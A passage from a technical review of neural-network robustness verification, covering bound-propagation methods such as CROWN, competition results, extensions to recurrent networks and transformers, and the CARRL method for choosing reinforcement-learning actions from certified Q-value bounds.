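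That 27% understates what CROWN can do, because some benchmarks exclude the easy cases. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team filtered out every image that plain CROWN could certify. SuperSimple proved none of the remaining instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200. On the CORA benchmark, which has a short time limit, SuperSimple proved 21 instances and the winner proved 25.

Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The tool uses α-CROWN-style slope optimisation and its own branch-and-bound solver. Apparently, a small team can now rebuild most of the state of the art from published ideas, although there has been little time to find bugs in a tool written this way.

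#### Wrong answers

The organisers count as errors both false answers and claimed counterexamples that the tool failed to supply in valid form. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955 errors, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out. SobolBox estimates output ranges by sampling and reports a proof when the sampled range looks safe. Its developer describes these proofs as unsound, and the tool received two penalties in 21 instances on one benchmark.

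For α,β-CROWN, the count was one of 3,373 instances. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because nobody knows the right answer for most instances. The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic formulas as networks, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, so the right answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench includes properties with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks, so a tool that reports one of those properties as proven has a bug.

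### Which networks are within reach

The results for α,β-CROWN on five of the 2026 benchmarks show what size does and doesn't mean.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins (remaining life of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
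| CORA (image classification) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks are the best measure of progress because Reluplex took so long to verify them. It originally needed from seconds to days per instance, and it never finished some of them. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

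A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters, about 18 times as many as the largest CIFAR-100 network, but only five of its inputs vary, and splitting a five-dimensional box is feasible. On the CIFAR-100 networks, all 3,072 pixel values can vary at once. These are residual networks with up to 19 convolutional layers, close to the standard ResNet-18 design. A verifier that decides 80% of hard instances on them within 100 seconds each is far ahead of anything available in 2018.

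The size of the perturbation matters just as much. MetaRoom, another benchmark, has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters that label objects in a room as the camera moves. It considers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof gives little assurance about larger movements, such as those of a robot going over a doorstep.

### How far training explains the successes

In these experiments, success rates often depended more on the network than on the verification method. Weng and colleagues also ran Fast-Lin on MNIST networks that had been adversarially trained (trained on attacked images) with ε = 0.3.

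| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.0221 | 0.173 | 7.8 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.112 | 13.6 |

Adversarial training increased the certified radius about 8- and 14-fold with the same bounding method, whereas switching from Fast-Lin to CROWN added 16% and 21%. Some of the growth must reflect real robustness, since adversarial training is designed to improve it, but part of it may come from the networks being easier to bound, with smaller weights or fewer unstable neurons. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

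Another 2026 benchmark, Relusplitter, shows that ease of bounding is a property of its own. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays exactly the same. Such a rewriting is easy to do by hand. If a neuron's input y is always between 1 and 3, its output is simply y, and Fast-Lin's lower bound of 1 is exact. But y also equals

2 + ReLU(y − 2) − ReLU(2 − y)

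and now both ReLUs are unstable. Fast-Lin's lower bound drops to 0.5, although nothing about the network's behaviour has changed. Training for verifiability pushes in the opposite direction, towards a network whose bounds are tight.

Much of the recent success relies on training networks to be easier to verify. The CIFAR-100 networks in the table were trained this way, with CROWN's bounds as part of the objective, so the 80% result applies only to networks of that kind. The ACAS Xu networks predate these training methods, but they are tiny. Neither result shows that α,β-CROWN could certify a multi-million-parameter image classifier trained only for accuracy.

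Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes an IBP bound with adversarial training, and then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Certified accuracy" is the share of images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Data and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
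| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The verifier decided 95% of the 60,000 instances, so for networks of this kind, little uncertainty remains between what can be certified and what attacks can break. But training networks this way lowers their accuracy, and those trained for ε = 8/255 label only 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with well over 90% for ordinary classifiers.

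Where timeouts remain, they can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At ε = 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds of computation per image, the certified accuracy is 66.0% for the standard network and 60.3% for the wide one. But any image that timed out might be robust, so the true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

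## Recurrent networks, transformers and other networks that do not classify images

The original versions of Fast-Lin and CROWN handle networks built from weighted sums and activation functions of one variable. Networks that process text or time series also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and some divide by such a quantity. Their inputs may be words, which cannot vary continuously. Backward substitution still works, but each new operation needs its own linear bounds, and each new kind of input set needs its own way to minimise the final linear function.

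### Planes that bound a product

Suppose x lies between l₁ and u₁, and y between l₂ and u₂. Then x − l₁ and y − l₂ are both nonnegative, so (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0. Expanding this and moving everything except xy to the other side gives a lower bound on xy that is linear in x and y. The other three pairings of a limit on x with a limit on y give three more bounds in the same way.

| Never negative | Resulting bound |
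|---|---|
| (x − l₁)(y − l₂) | xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂ |
| (u₁ − x)(u₂ − y) | xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂ |
| (x − l₁)(u₂ − y) | xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂ |
| (u₁ − x)(y − l₂) | xy ≤ l₂x + u₁y − u₁l₂ |

Each bound is a plane over the box, and its error at any point is the expression in the left column. The error is largest at one corner, where it equals the product of the widths of the x and y intervals. Halving both widths therefore cuts the largest error to a quarter.

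*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses planes that leave the smallest volume between themselves and the surface xy. Both lower planes in the table achieve this minimum, as do both upper planes, so the paper uses one of each.

Keeping only one can be costly. Take x = 1 + s and y = 1 − s, where the input s is between −1 and 1. Both x and y range from 0 to 2, and their product is 1 − s², which ranges from 0 to 1. Both lower planes give the exact minimum, 0. The upper bounds are much looser:

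| Upper bound on xy | As a function of s | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | – | 4 |
| Plane 2x | 2 + 2s | 4 |
| Plane 2y | 2 − 2s | 4 |
| Average of the two planes | 2 | 2 |
| True product | 1 − s² | 1 |

Any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, and here the average is much tighter than either plane because the terms in s cancel. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) choose a weight α between 0 and 1 for each product. They show that this is the same problem as choosing the lower slope of an unstable ReLU, so CROWN's area rule and α-CROWN's gradient search can both be used to choose α.

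No plane can give an upper bound below 2 in this example. A plane above xy must be at least 0 at the corner (0, 0) and at least 4 at (2, 2), so it is at least 2 at the midpoint (1, 1). The input s = 0 produces that midpoint, where the true product is 1.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one frame at a time, using the same weights at every step to update a vector called the hidden state. Unrolled over time, it is a feed-forward network with one layer per step, and each layer takes in a new frame. Backward substitution produces a set of coefficients for each frame, and the closed form for the minimum subtracts ε times the dual norm of each set.

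Many recurrent networks also contain products. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second vector, the cell state c, and computes it and the hidden state a at step k as

cₖ = fₖcₖ₋₁ + iₖgₖ

aₖ = oₖ tanh(cₖ)

The gates f, i and o are sigmoids with values between 0 and 1, and g is a tanh. All four depend on the current frame and the previous hidden state. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) extended CROWN to these networks by bounding each product, such as sigmoid(v)·tanh(z), between two planes in v and z. They found the planes by gradient descent.

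Ko and colleagues tested 12 networks that read MNIST digits as sequences of 4, 7 or 14 frames. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii for two sizes of network, next to the size of the perturbations an attack needed.

| Network | Frames | Certified radius | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent, 64 neurons | 4 | 0.0219 | 0.296 | 14 |
| Plain recurrent, 64 neurons | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.266 | 20 |
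| Plain recurrent, 64 neurons | 14 | 0.0087 | 0.327 | 38 |
| LSTM, 32 neurons | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| LSTM, 32 neurons | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| LSTM, 32 neurons | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

Going from 4 to 14 frames cuts the certified radius by half or more, although the attack needs a slightly larger perturbation. This is probably because loose intervals at early steps loosen those at later ones, as in deep image classifiers. Some of the gap between the certified radius and the attack's perturbation may be avoidable, because Ko and colleagues certify a label by checking that the lower bound on its score is at least the upper bound on every rival's score. This is usually looser than bounding the difference between the scores directly.

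Certified radii can also suggest which parts of a sequence matter most to a network. Ko and colleagues perturbed one frame at a time in the input to a network that classifies handwritten digits from a series of pen movements. Later movements tended to have larger radii, which they attribute to later points having less influence on the digit's overall shape. But an early movement's effect also passes through more steps, each of which loosens the bound, and this could produce the same pattern. Looseness can't be the whole explanation, because in one example the first movement also had a fairly large radius. In a question classifier, the words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location.

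The search for planes was slow. Certifying 1,000 inputs to the LSTMs took about four hours with 4 frames and a day with 14, on a server with 16 graphics processors. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), a later method called Cert-RNN gave tighter bounds and ran at least 19 times faster. Cert-RNN encloses the possible inputs in a zonotope, a shape described by a centre and a list of error terms that several coordinates can share.

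### Attention and softmax

A transformer represents each token of a text, roughly a word or part of one, as a vector. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each vector by linear maps. The score of position j at position i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ at one position into positive weights that add up to 1:

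weight of j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

An attention head multiplies queries by keys to compute its weights, then multiplies each value by its weight and sums the results. All of these quantities vary with the input, so verification requires bounds on the product of two varying quantities at both steps.

Shi and colleagues build the softmax bound from simpler ones. The exponential curves upwards, so they use a chord as its upper line and a tangent as its lower line. They bound the reciprocal 1/x in the same way and treat the division as multiplication by the reciprocal. The denominator's lower bound must stay positive, which restricts where the tangent can touch the exponential. If a score lies between 0 and 1, the tangent at the midpoint equals 0.82 at score 0, where the true exponential is 1. If the score lies between 0 and 4, the restriction moves the tangent point to 0.99, and the tangent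 equals only 0.027 at score 0. The upper bound on the reciprocal can then be far too large.

Bounding softmax in separate steps also brings back the dependency problem. With two scores that both range from 0 to 4, the largest possible numerator is e⁴, about 55, and the smallest possible denominator is 2. Dividing one by the other gives an upper bound of about 27 on the weight, but softmax weights never exceed 1. The bound is too high because the calculation lets the same score be 4 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator.

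*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) avoids much of this by bounding softmax as a single function. Linear bounds derived this way certified significantly more images than the earlier bounds in tests on three small attention networks, with 500 images for each network. They also did better on a transformer that classifies sentence sentiment. The auto_LiRPA library now uses these softmax bounds by default.

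Attention also makes backward substitution slow, because every position's output depends on every other position. For n positions, the number of coefficient matrices grows with n². Shi and colleagues reduce this to n by carrying linear bounds forwards through the attention layers, as functions of only the few words that can change. They still substitute backwards through the other layers, where positions don't mix. On small one-word tests with Yelp reviews under ℓ2, the three options compared as follows:

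| Direction of propagation | Average certified radius | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 0.599 | 12.4 |
| Backwards only | 0.947 | 140.4 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 |

Forward propagation alone gives looser bounds because it multiplies the gap between the upper and lower bounds by the absolute values of the weights, so errors with opposite signs cannot cancel.

### Certifying whole text classifiers

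Shi and colleagues certified transformers with one to three layers that label a text as positive or negative. They used 10 correctly classified texts from each of two datasets, Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and perturbed the vector of one word at a time. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The ℓ2 averages are:

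| Layers | Certified, Yelp | Nearest word, Yelp | Ratio | Certified, SST | Nearest word, SST | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

The distance to the nearest word hardly changes as layers are added, while the certified radius on Yelp shrinks by a factor of almost seven. IBP is useless here, with an average radius below one billionth at three layers on both datasets. The ratios may understate how tight the certified radii are, because a vector that corresponds to no word could change the label at a shorter distance than any real word does.

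Even loose radii can tell us something about the model. Shi and colleagues used a one-layer model's radii to pick the word in each of 100 SST sentences to which its decision was least sensitive. People had rated these words an average of 0.01 away from neutral, on a scale that runs to 2, compared with 0.40 for words picked by the size of the gradient.

These results depend on removing a division from layer normalisation, which normally subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Shi and colleagues removed the division because it can make the bounds very loose. The standard deviation involves squares, and when an entry may be positive or negative, their linear lower bound on its square is 0. If many entries can change sign, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small, and dividing by it gives an enormous upper bound. On the one-layer Yelp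 model, removing the division raised the certified radius from about 0.1% to 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, while accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.5%. In 2020 they considered pretrained models such as BERT too hard to certify tightly.

Liu and colleagues have since moved to deeper models by using both pairs of product planes. They tested 10 sentiment classifiers on 140 tasks each, with ℓ1 perturbations of one word. The classifiers were TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT, and other transformers with up to six layers. The six-layer models again omit the division in normalisation.

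With one layer, the extra planes made little difference. With six layers, optimising the weights α gave certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's, and the simple area rule gave radii up to 1.8 times as large. On TinyBERT the gain reached about 2.7 times. The optimised version did worse than the earlier method on only one task, but it is slow. On the six-layer SST model it took an average of 16 minutes per task, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method and 13 seconds for the area rule.

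### Single attention heads in GPT-2

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studies a much smaller problem inside a larger model, GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 entries. Ataei bounds how far the output of one head can move along a chosen direction when its input vectors change slightly. This bound does not guarantee anything about the word the whole model predicts next.

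The difficulty comes from the product of query and key. The exact worst case for an attention head, softmax included, takes polynomial time to compute if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query can vary and the vectors lie in boxes.

Ataei's method, a semidefinite relaxation, puts the products of a head's variables into one matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which limits how the products can vary together. CROWN bounds each product separately, so it can combine worst cases that no single input produces, as in the example with x = 1 + s and y = 1 − s. Ataei proves that methods that bound one operation at a time always bound the curved part of a function by the sum of the separate maxima, and that for a single layer of operations no choice of slopes avoids this. The variance inside layer normalisation is an extreme case. If a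 vector can move by a total distance ρ, one entry can move by nearly ρ only if the other 767 stay almost still. Bounding each square separately lets every entry move the full distance at once, which overstates the change in variance by a factor of 767.

Ataei tested all 144 heads on five short prompts. The bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Their remaining error depended strongly on the perturbation size. In the table, the median gap is the distance between the bound and the worst output found, as a share of how far the output can move.

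| Perturbation, as a share of each vector's length | Median gap | Cases with a gap of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 88% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 37% |
| 2% | 21% | 24% |

Halving a small perturbation cuts the absolute gap to about a quarter, as Ataei's theory predicts. But GPT-2's attention scores are very sensitive. In the median case, a 1% perturbation makes the guaranteed upper bound on some token's attention weight about 14 times the lower bound, and at that size even the semidefinite bounds are loose on most heads.

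Recent work has certified whole six-layer text classifiers and individual heads of a 2019 language model. Both are far smaller than the language models now in use, and neither certificate covers the text a complete language model generates.

### Word substitutions

A certified radius around a word's vector may be of little use for judging robustness to real changes in a text. Liu and colleagues warn that the ball of that radius may contain few meaningful words, since most points near a word's vector correspond to no word. A synonym can also lie outside the ball. For text, it is more natural to list the allowed replacements for each word and certify the network against them.

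Backward substitution suits this well. It produces a linear function of the vectors, with coefficients Aᵢ for the word at position i and a constant d. Writing e(w) for the vector of word w, the minimum over all allowed texts is

d + Σᵢ min over allowed words w at position i of Aᵢ·e(w)

The function is a sum over positions, so each position can be minimised separately. A sentence of 20 words with eight options for each has about 10¹⁸ versions, but finding the minimum requires evaluating only 160 terms. If an adversary may replace at most three words, one computes the largest possible drop at each position and subtracts the three largest from the original sentence's value. The same calculation gives the hidden neurons' intervals. The final bound can still be loose because the linear function is only a bound on the network.

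Another approach is to enclose the allowed words' vectors in a box and use the ordinary closed form. Liu and colleagues suggest combining their verifier with methods of this kind. A box is simple but includes points that are not on the list. If a word's two options have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the linear function has coefficients (1, −1), its minimum over the list is 0. The smallest box around the two vectors also contains (0, 1), where the function is −1.

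Xu and colleagues' library accepts perturbation sets other than distance balls, so a user can supply a list of words and a rule for minimising over it. Ataei shows that, for a single attention head, the exact worst case over listed substitutions can be computed efficiently even when the query changes, whereas the same problem over boxes is NP-hard.

### General graphs and other nonlinear functions

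Xu and colleagues showed that a program can combine the bounds of individual operations for any network. When a value feeds two later operations, as with a connection that skips a layer, the program adds the two coefficients. For example, coefficients of 3 and −2 add to 1, so dependence shared by the two branches can cancel.

The resulting bounds may still be loose, and the usual remedy is to split the problem into cases, as branch and bound does. A ReLU has an obvious splitting point at zero, because it is linear on each side, but a sigmoid, a sine or a product has no such point. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to these functions with a method called GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table for the verifier to look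 up during a run. To decide which neuron to split, it uses the linear bounds to estimate how much each split would help.

The product from the start of this section shows why the splitting point matters. Splitting at x = 1 gives a first case with x between 0 and 1 and y between 1 and 2. One of its upper planes is x + y − 1, which equals 1 for every s. The second case gives the same bound, so this split lowers the upper bound from 2 to the true maximum of 1. Splitting at x = 0.5 leaves a larger second case, with x between 0.5 and 2 and y between 0 and 1.5. Its two upper planes are 1.25 + s and 2 − 2s, and their best weighted average gives an upper bound of 1.5.

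GenBaB can also verify calculations that combine a neural network with other operations. One application is AC optimal power flow, the problem of choosing the cheapest generator settings for an alternating-current grid within the grid's physical limits. The power-flow equations multiply voltages by one another and by sines and cosines of phase angles, so a verifier that handles only ReLUs cannot represent them directly.

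Other engineering networks need none of these extensions. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, for example, are ordinary ReLU networks. Verifiers prove properties of the advice these networks give at a single moment, not of the flight path that follows from it.

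## Choosing actions from guaranteed Q-value bounds

A verifier checks the ACAS Xu networks once, before deployment. CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL) computes bounds while the agent is running and uses them to choose its actions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) proposed the basic method. At each step, it computes a Fast-Lin lower bound on each action's Q-value over all states consistent with the observation, then chooses the action with the highest bound. Everett and colleagues later added proofs about the method's choices and more experiments.

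CARRL needs no retraining. It uses an ordinary Q-network trained on clean observations and changes only the rule for choosing an action from the network's outputs. The 2020 survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this approach with defences that detect manipulated inputs but do not propose an alternative action.

### The decision rule

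Suppose the agent observes s_obs and knows that the true state lies in the perturbation set around it. Each action a then has an exact worst case, Q_min(a), which is the network's lowest Q-value for that action anywhere in the set. Everett and colleagues call the action with the highest exact worst case the robust-optimal action. Finding Q_min(a) exactly takes too long for a robot that has to act in real time, so CARRL compares Fast-Lin's lower bounds, Q_l(a), instead. For every action,

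Q_l(a) ≤ LP relaxation ≤ Q_min(a) ≤ Q(s_obs, a)

An undefended agent compares only the last of these numbers. If the perturbation limit is zero, all four are equal and CARRL acts exactly like the undefended agent.

### A separate limit for each input

Fast-Lin's backward substitution gives a linear lower bound, A·s + d, on each action's Q-value throughout the set. CARRL replaces the single radius used for images with a vector ε that has one limit per input.

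To find the minimum, write the state as s = s_obs + ε⊙y, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and y has ℓp norm at most 1. Then

A·s + d = A·(ε⊙y) + A·s_obs + d = (ε⊙A)·y + A·s_obs + d

The dual-norm argument for a single radius then applies to ε⊙A, which gives

Q_l(a) = −‖ε⊙A‖_q + A·s_obs + d

With coefficients A = (3, −4, 2) and limits ε = (0.1, 0.5, 0), the formula subtracts 0.3 + 2 + 0 = 2.3 under the ℓ∞ norm. The zero limit means that the agent knows the third input exactly. If all three inputs shared a single limit, it would have to be 0.5 to cover the second input, and the formula would subtract 0.5 × (3 + 4 + 2) = 4.5.

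With norms other than ℓ∞, CARRL's bounds are looser than they need to be, because it identifies unstable neurons as if every input could reach its own limit at the same time and accounts for the norm only in the last step. The navigation experiments used ℓ∞, where this makes no difference.

### Three claims about the chosen action

Everett and colleagues make three claims about these rules. The first is that the robust-optimal rule avoids bad actions when there is a safe alternative. Suppose an action's Q-value is at most q in some possible state, while another action's Q-value is above q in every possible state. The first action's exact worst-case Q-value is lower than the second's, so the rule never picks it. An undefended agent might pick it, because it evaluates actions only at the observed state.

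This claim is about exact worst cases, but CARRL computes only lower bounds on them. The bad action's lower bound cannot exceed its exact worst case, so it is at most q. If the safe action's lower bound is above q, CARRL will therefore not choose the bad action. If the safe action's bound is too loose to exceed q, CARRL can still choose the bad action.

The second claim is that CARRL chooses the robust-optimal action if the computed bounds are a strictly monotonic function of the exact worst cases. The function has to be increasing, since a decreasing one would reverse the order. An agent can't check this condition in general without the exact values, but it can check while running whether any neuron is unstable. If none is, Fast-Lin's bounds are exact, so the condition holds.

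The third claim is a certificate, a limit on how much the chosen action can lose. Let s₀ be the unknown true state, a** the best action there, c the action CARRL chose, and Q_u(a) a guaranteed upper bound computed like Q_l(a). Then

0 ≤ Q(s₀, a**) − Q(s₀, c) ≤ max over a of Q_u(a) − Q_l(c)

The left inequality holds because a** is the best action in s₀. The right one holds because s₀ is in the perturbation set, so Q(s₀, a**) is at most the largest upper bound and Q(s₀, c) is at least Q_l(c).

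"Certified" therefore means something different here than it does for a classifier. Another action might have been better than the one CARRL chose, but the certificate bounds how much better. No amount of computation could guarantee the best action for the true state, because the observation does not reveal that state.

### Choice and certificate in the worked network

The earlier Q-network with one input and two actions illustrates these claims. The observation is 0 and the true state is between −2 and 2.

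| Bounds | Lower, action 1 | Lower, action 2 | Upper, action 1 | Upper, action 2 | Choice | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | −0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| CROWN | −1 | −1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Fast-Lin | −1.5 | −1.25 | 4 | 2.25 | 2 | 5.25 |

With Fast-Lin's bounds, which CARRL uses, the agent picks action 2. With CROWN's bounds or the exact ones, it picks action 1, which is the right choice in every possible state because Q₁ always exceeds Q₂ by at least 0.5. The first claim does not help Fast-Lin here because, although Q₁ is never below 0 and Q₂ can be as low as −0.5, Fast-Lin's lower bound on Q₁ is only −1.5.

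An undefended agent would always choose action 1, so no attack on its observations could change its choice. Adding the defence makes this agent worse because it leads the agent to choose action 2. If the true state is 2, that action is worth 1.5, while action 1 is worth 4.

CROWN's bounds correct the choice at this observation but not at every other one. Suppose the agent observes 2, so the true state is between 0 and 4. The exact worst-case Q-values are 1 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2, so action 1 is the better choice. CROWN's lower bounds are 0 and 0.5, so the agent still picks action 2.

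The certificates are loose mostly because they subtract the lowest value of the chosen action from the highest value of any action, even when these values occur in different states. Action 1 loses nothing in any state, yet CROWN's certificate guarantees only that the loss is at most 5. Exact bounds would still give 4, because the highest value is 4, at s = 2, and the lowest value of action 1 is 0, at states at or below −1.

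Bounding the differences between actions' Q-values would remove it, as bounding margins did for classification. For each rival action, one treats the rival's Q-value minus the chosen action's as a single output and computes an upper bound on it. CROWN's upper bound on Q₂ − Q₁ is −0.5, which proves that choosing action 1 loses nothing. For action 2, Fast-Lin's upper bound on Q₁ − Q₂ is 2.5, which is exactly the largest possible loss and less than half of the 5.25 in the table. This takes one more backward pass per rival.

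An agent could also use these differences to choose the action with the smallest guaranteed upper bound on its loss. Even with Fast-Lin's bounds, it would then choose action 1, which loses at most 1, compared with at most 2.5 for action 2. This goal, known in decision theory as minimax regret, can conflict with choosing the action with the best worst case.

### Why loose bounds can still rank actions correctly

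An agent needs only the order of the bounds, so errors that lower every bound equally do no harm. Let e(a) be the looseness of an action's bound, Q_min(a) − Q_l(a), and let b be the robust-optimal action. CARRL chose c because Q_l(c) is at least Q_l(b). Rewriting both bounds in terms of the exact worst cases gives

Q_min(b) − Q_min(c) ≤ e(b) − e(c)

The left side is the worst-case value CARRL gives up, and the right side depends only on the difference between the two errors. In the worked network, CROWN's lower bounds are too low by exactly 1 for both actions, so they rank the actions correctly. Fast-Lin's are too low by 1.5 for action 1 and 0.75 for action 2. This difference of 0.75 is larger than the true gap of 0.5 between the actions, so Fast-Lin reverses their order.

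All actions in a Q-network share the same hidden layers and differ only in the last layer's weights. Part of the looseness in the bounds is therefore likely to affect all actions similarly, although opposite signs in the last layer can make the errors very unequal, as they did for Q₂.

Everett and colleagues compared two agents on a simulated robot that avoids pedestrians, one using Fast-Lin's bounds and the other using bounds from the full LP relaxation. Over 60 episodes, the two sets of bounds led to the same action on more than 99% of time steps for ε below 0.1, and the agents earned similar rewards. The choices diverged at larger ε. Because Fast-Lin's bounds are lower, they act somewhat like a larger ε, so the Fast-Lin agent did slightly better when ε was too small for the attack and slightly worse when it was too large.

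This is good evidence that solving a linear program is not worth the extra computation for small perturbations in this task. It is weaker evidence that CARRL finds the robust-optimal action, because the LP relaxation is also loose and the experiment did not compare either rule with exact worst cases. Some of the agreement is also automatic, since both rules reduce to the undefended rule as ε approaches zero.

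In an example from the same simulator, only two inputs were uncertain, so Everett and colleagues could sample the possible states exhaustively to see how loose the bounds were. For small ε, the bounds were close to the lowest sampled Q-values. For the largest ε, the lowest sampled value for one action was 0.3, but Fast-Lin's bound was 0.16. That gap of 0.14 is more than half the collision penalty of 0.25.

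Lütjens and colleagues described Fast-Lin's bound as within 10% of the true one. Weng and colleagues found a gap of about that size only between Fast-Lin and an LP-based method. The exact radii they could compute were more than twice as large as Fast-Lin's.

### Two variants

Everett and colleagues also propose a rule for designers who want predictable outcomes. It scores each action by its worst-case Q-value minus a penalty for a wide range of possible Q-values, weighted by an adjustable λ. At λ = 0 this is the robust-optimal rule, and as λ grows, it comes to select the least sensitive action regardless of performance.

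In the worked network, exact Q-values range from 0 to 4 for action 1 and from −0.5 to 1.5 for action 2. If the penalty is λ times the width of the range, the scores are −4λ and −0.5 − 2λ, so action 2 scores higher for any λ above 0.25. The rule then selects action 2 because its value varies less, even though it is worse in every state.

The other variant is for agents that have a policy network instead of Q-values. The network outputs logits, which softmax turns into action probabilities. CARRL can bound the logits and take the action with the highest lower bound. Logits are a less natural scale for this comparison than Q-values, because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged but can change which action has the highest lower bound if that number differs between states.

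### Cartpole and pedestrian experiments

In cartpole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns one point per time step, up to 200, and fails when the pole tilts more than 12°. The network has two layers of four neurons, and its inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The experiment used the same limit for all four inputs, despite the case for separate limits.

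| Disturbance | Undefended reward | Reward with CARRL | CARRL's ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | – |
| Attack, 0.075 | 105 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Uniform noise, ±0.25 (2019 version) | 141 | 180 | 0.05 |

The attack is large for Cartpole, where 0.075 radians (4.3°) is over a third of the pole tilt that ends an episode. CARRL still recovered all of the lost reward. In the 2019 noise experiment, where the undefended agent scored 199 without noise, CARRL recovered about two thirds of the lost reward.

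The guarantee fully covers the attack experiment, because the limit of 0.1 includes everything the attacker could do. In the noise experiment, the limit was 0.05, but the noise went up to 0.25 on each of four inputs. If the errors are independent, all four stay within 0.05 on only about one step in 600. On the other steps, the true state was outside the set that CARRL considered, so the proofs do not explain why caution improved the result from 141 to 180.

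The pedestrian task is closer to a real use. The agent moves at 1 m/s and chooses among 11 heading changes while another agent crosses its path. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and 0 otherwise. The Q-network has two layers of 64 neurons, and only the other agent's two position coordinates are uncertain. Each data point is an average over five random seeds, with 100 trials per seed.

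Without the defence, larger attacks and more noise caused many more collisions. Increasing CARRL's ε reduced collisions and, up to about 0.1, also raised the reward. The benefit was greatest under the strongest disturbances, an attack of 0.23 m and noise of about half a metre. In one illustrated run, position noise of ±0.4 m made the undefended agent collide, while CARRL with ε = 0.1, again smaller than the noise, went around the obstacle and reached the goal.

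A simpler defence is to treat the other agent as larger than it is. Everett and colleagues compared this with CARRL in two example states. Enlarging the agent gave each action a Q-value below CARRL's guaranteed bound, so it was more pessimistic than even a loose worst case. This defence is also specific to collision avoidance.

CARRL was also tested against an agent that deliberately steers into its path. Position uncertainty made CARRL keep a greater distance, which reduced collisions, though the effect on reward was smaller than against false observations. No certificate applies here, because the bounds cover errors in the observed position but not changes in the other agent's behaviour.

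#### Run times

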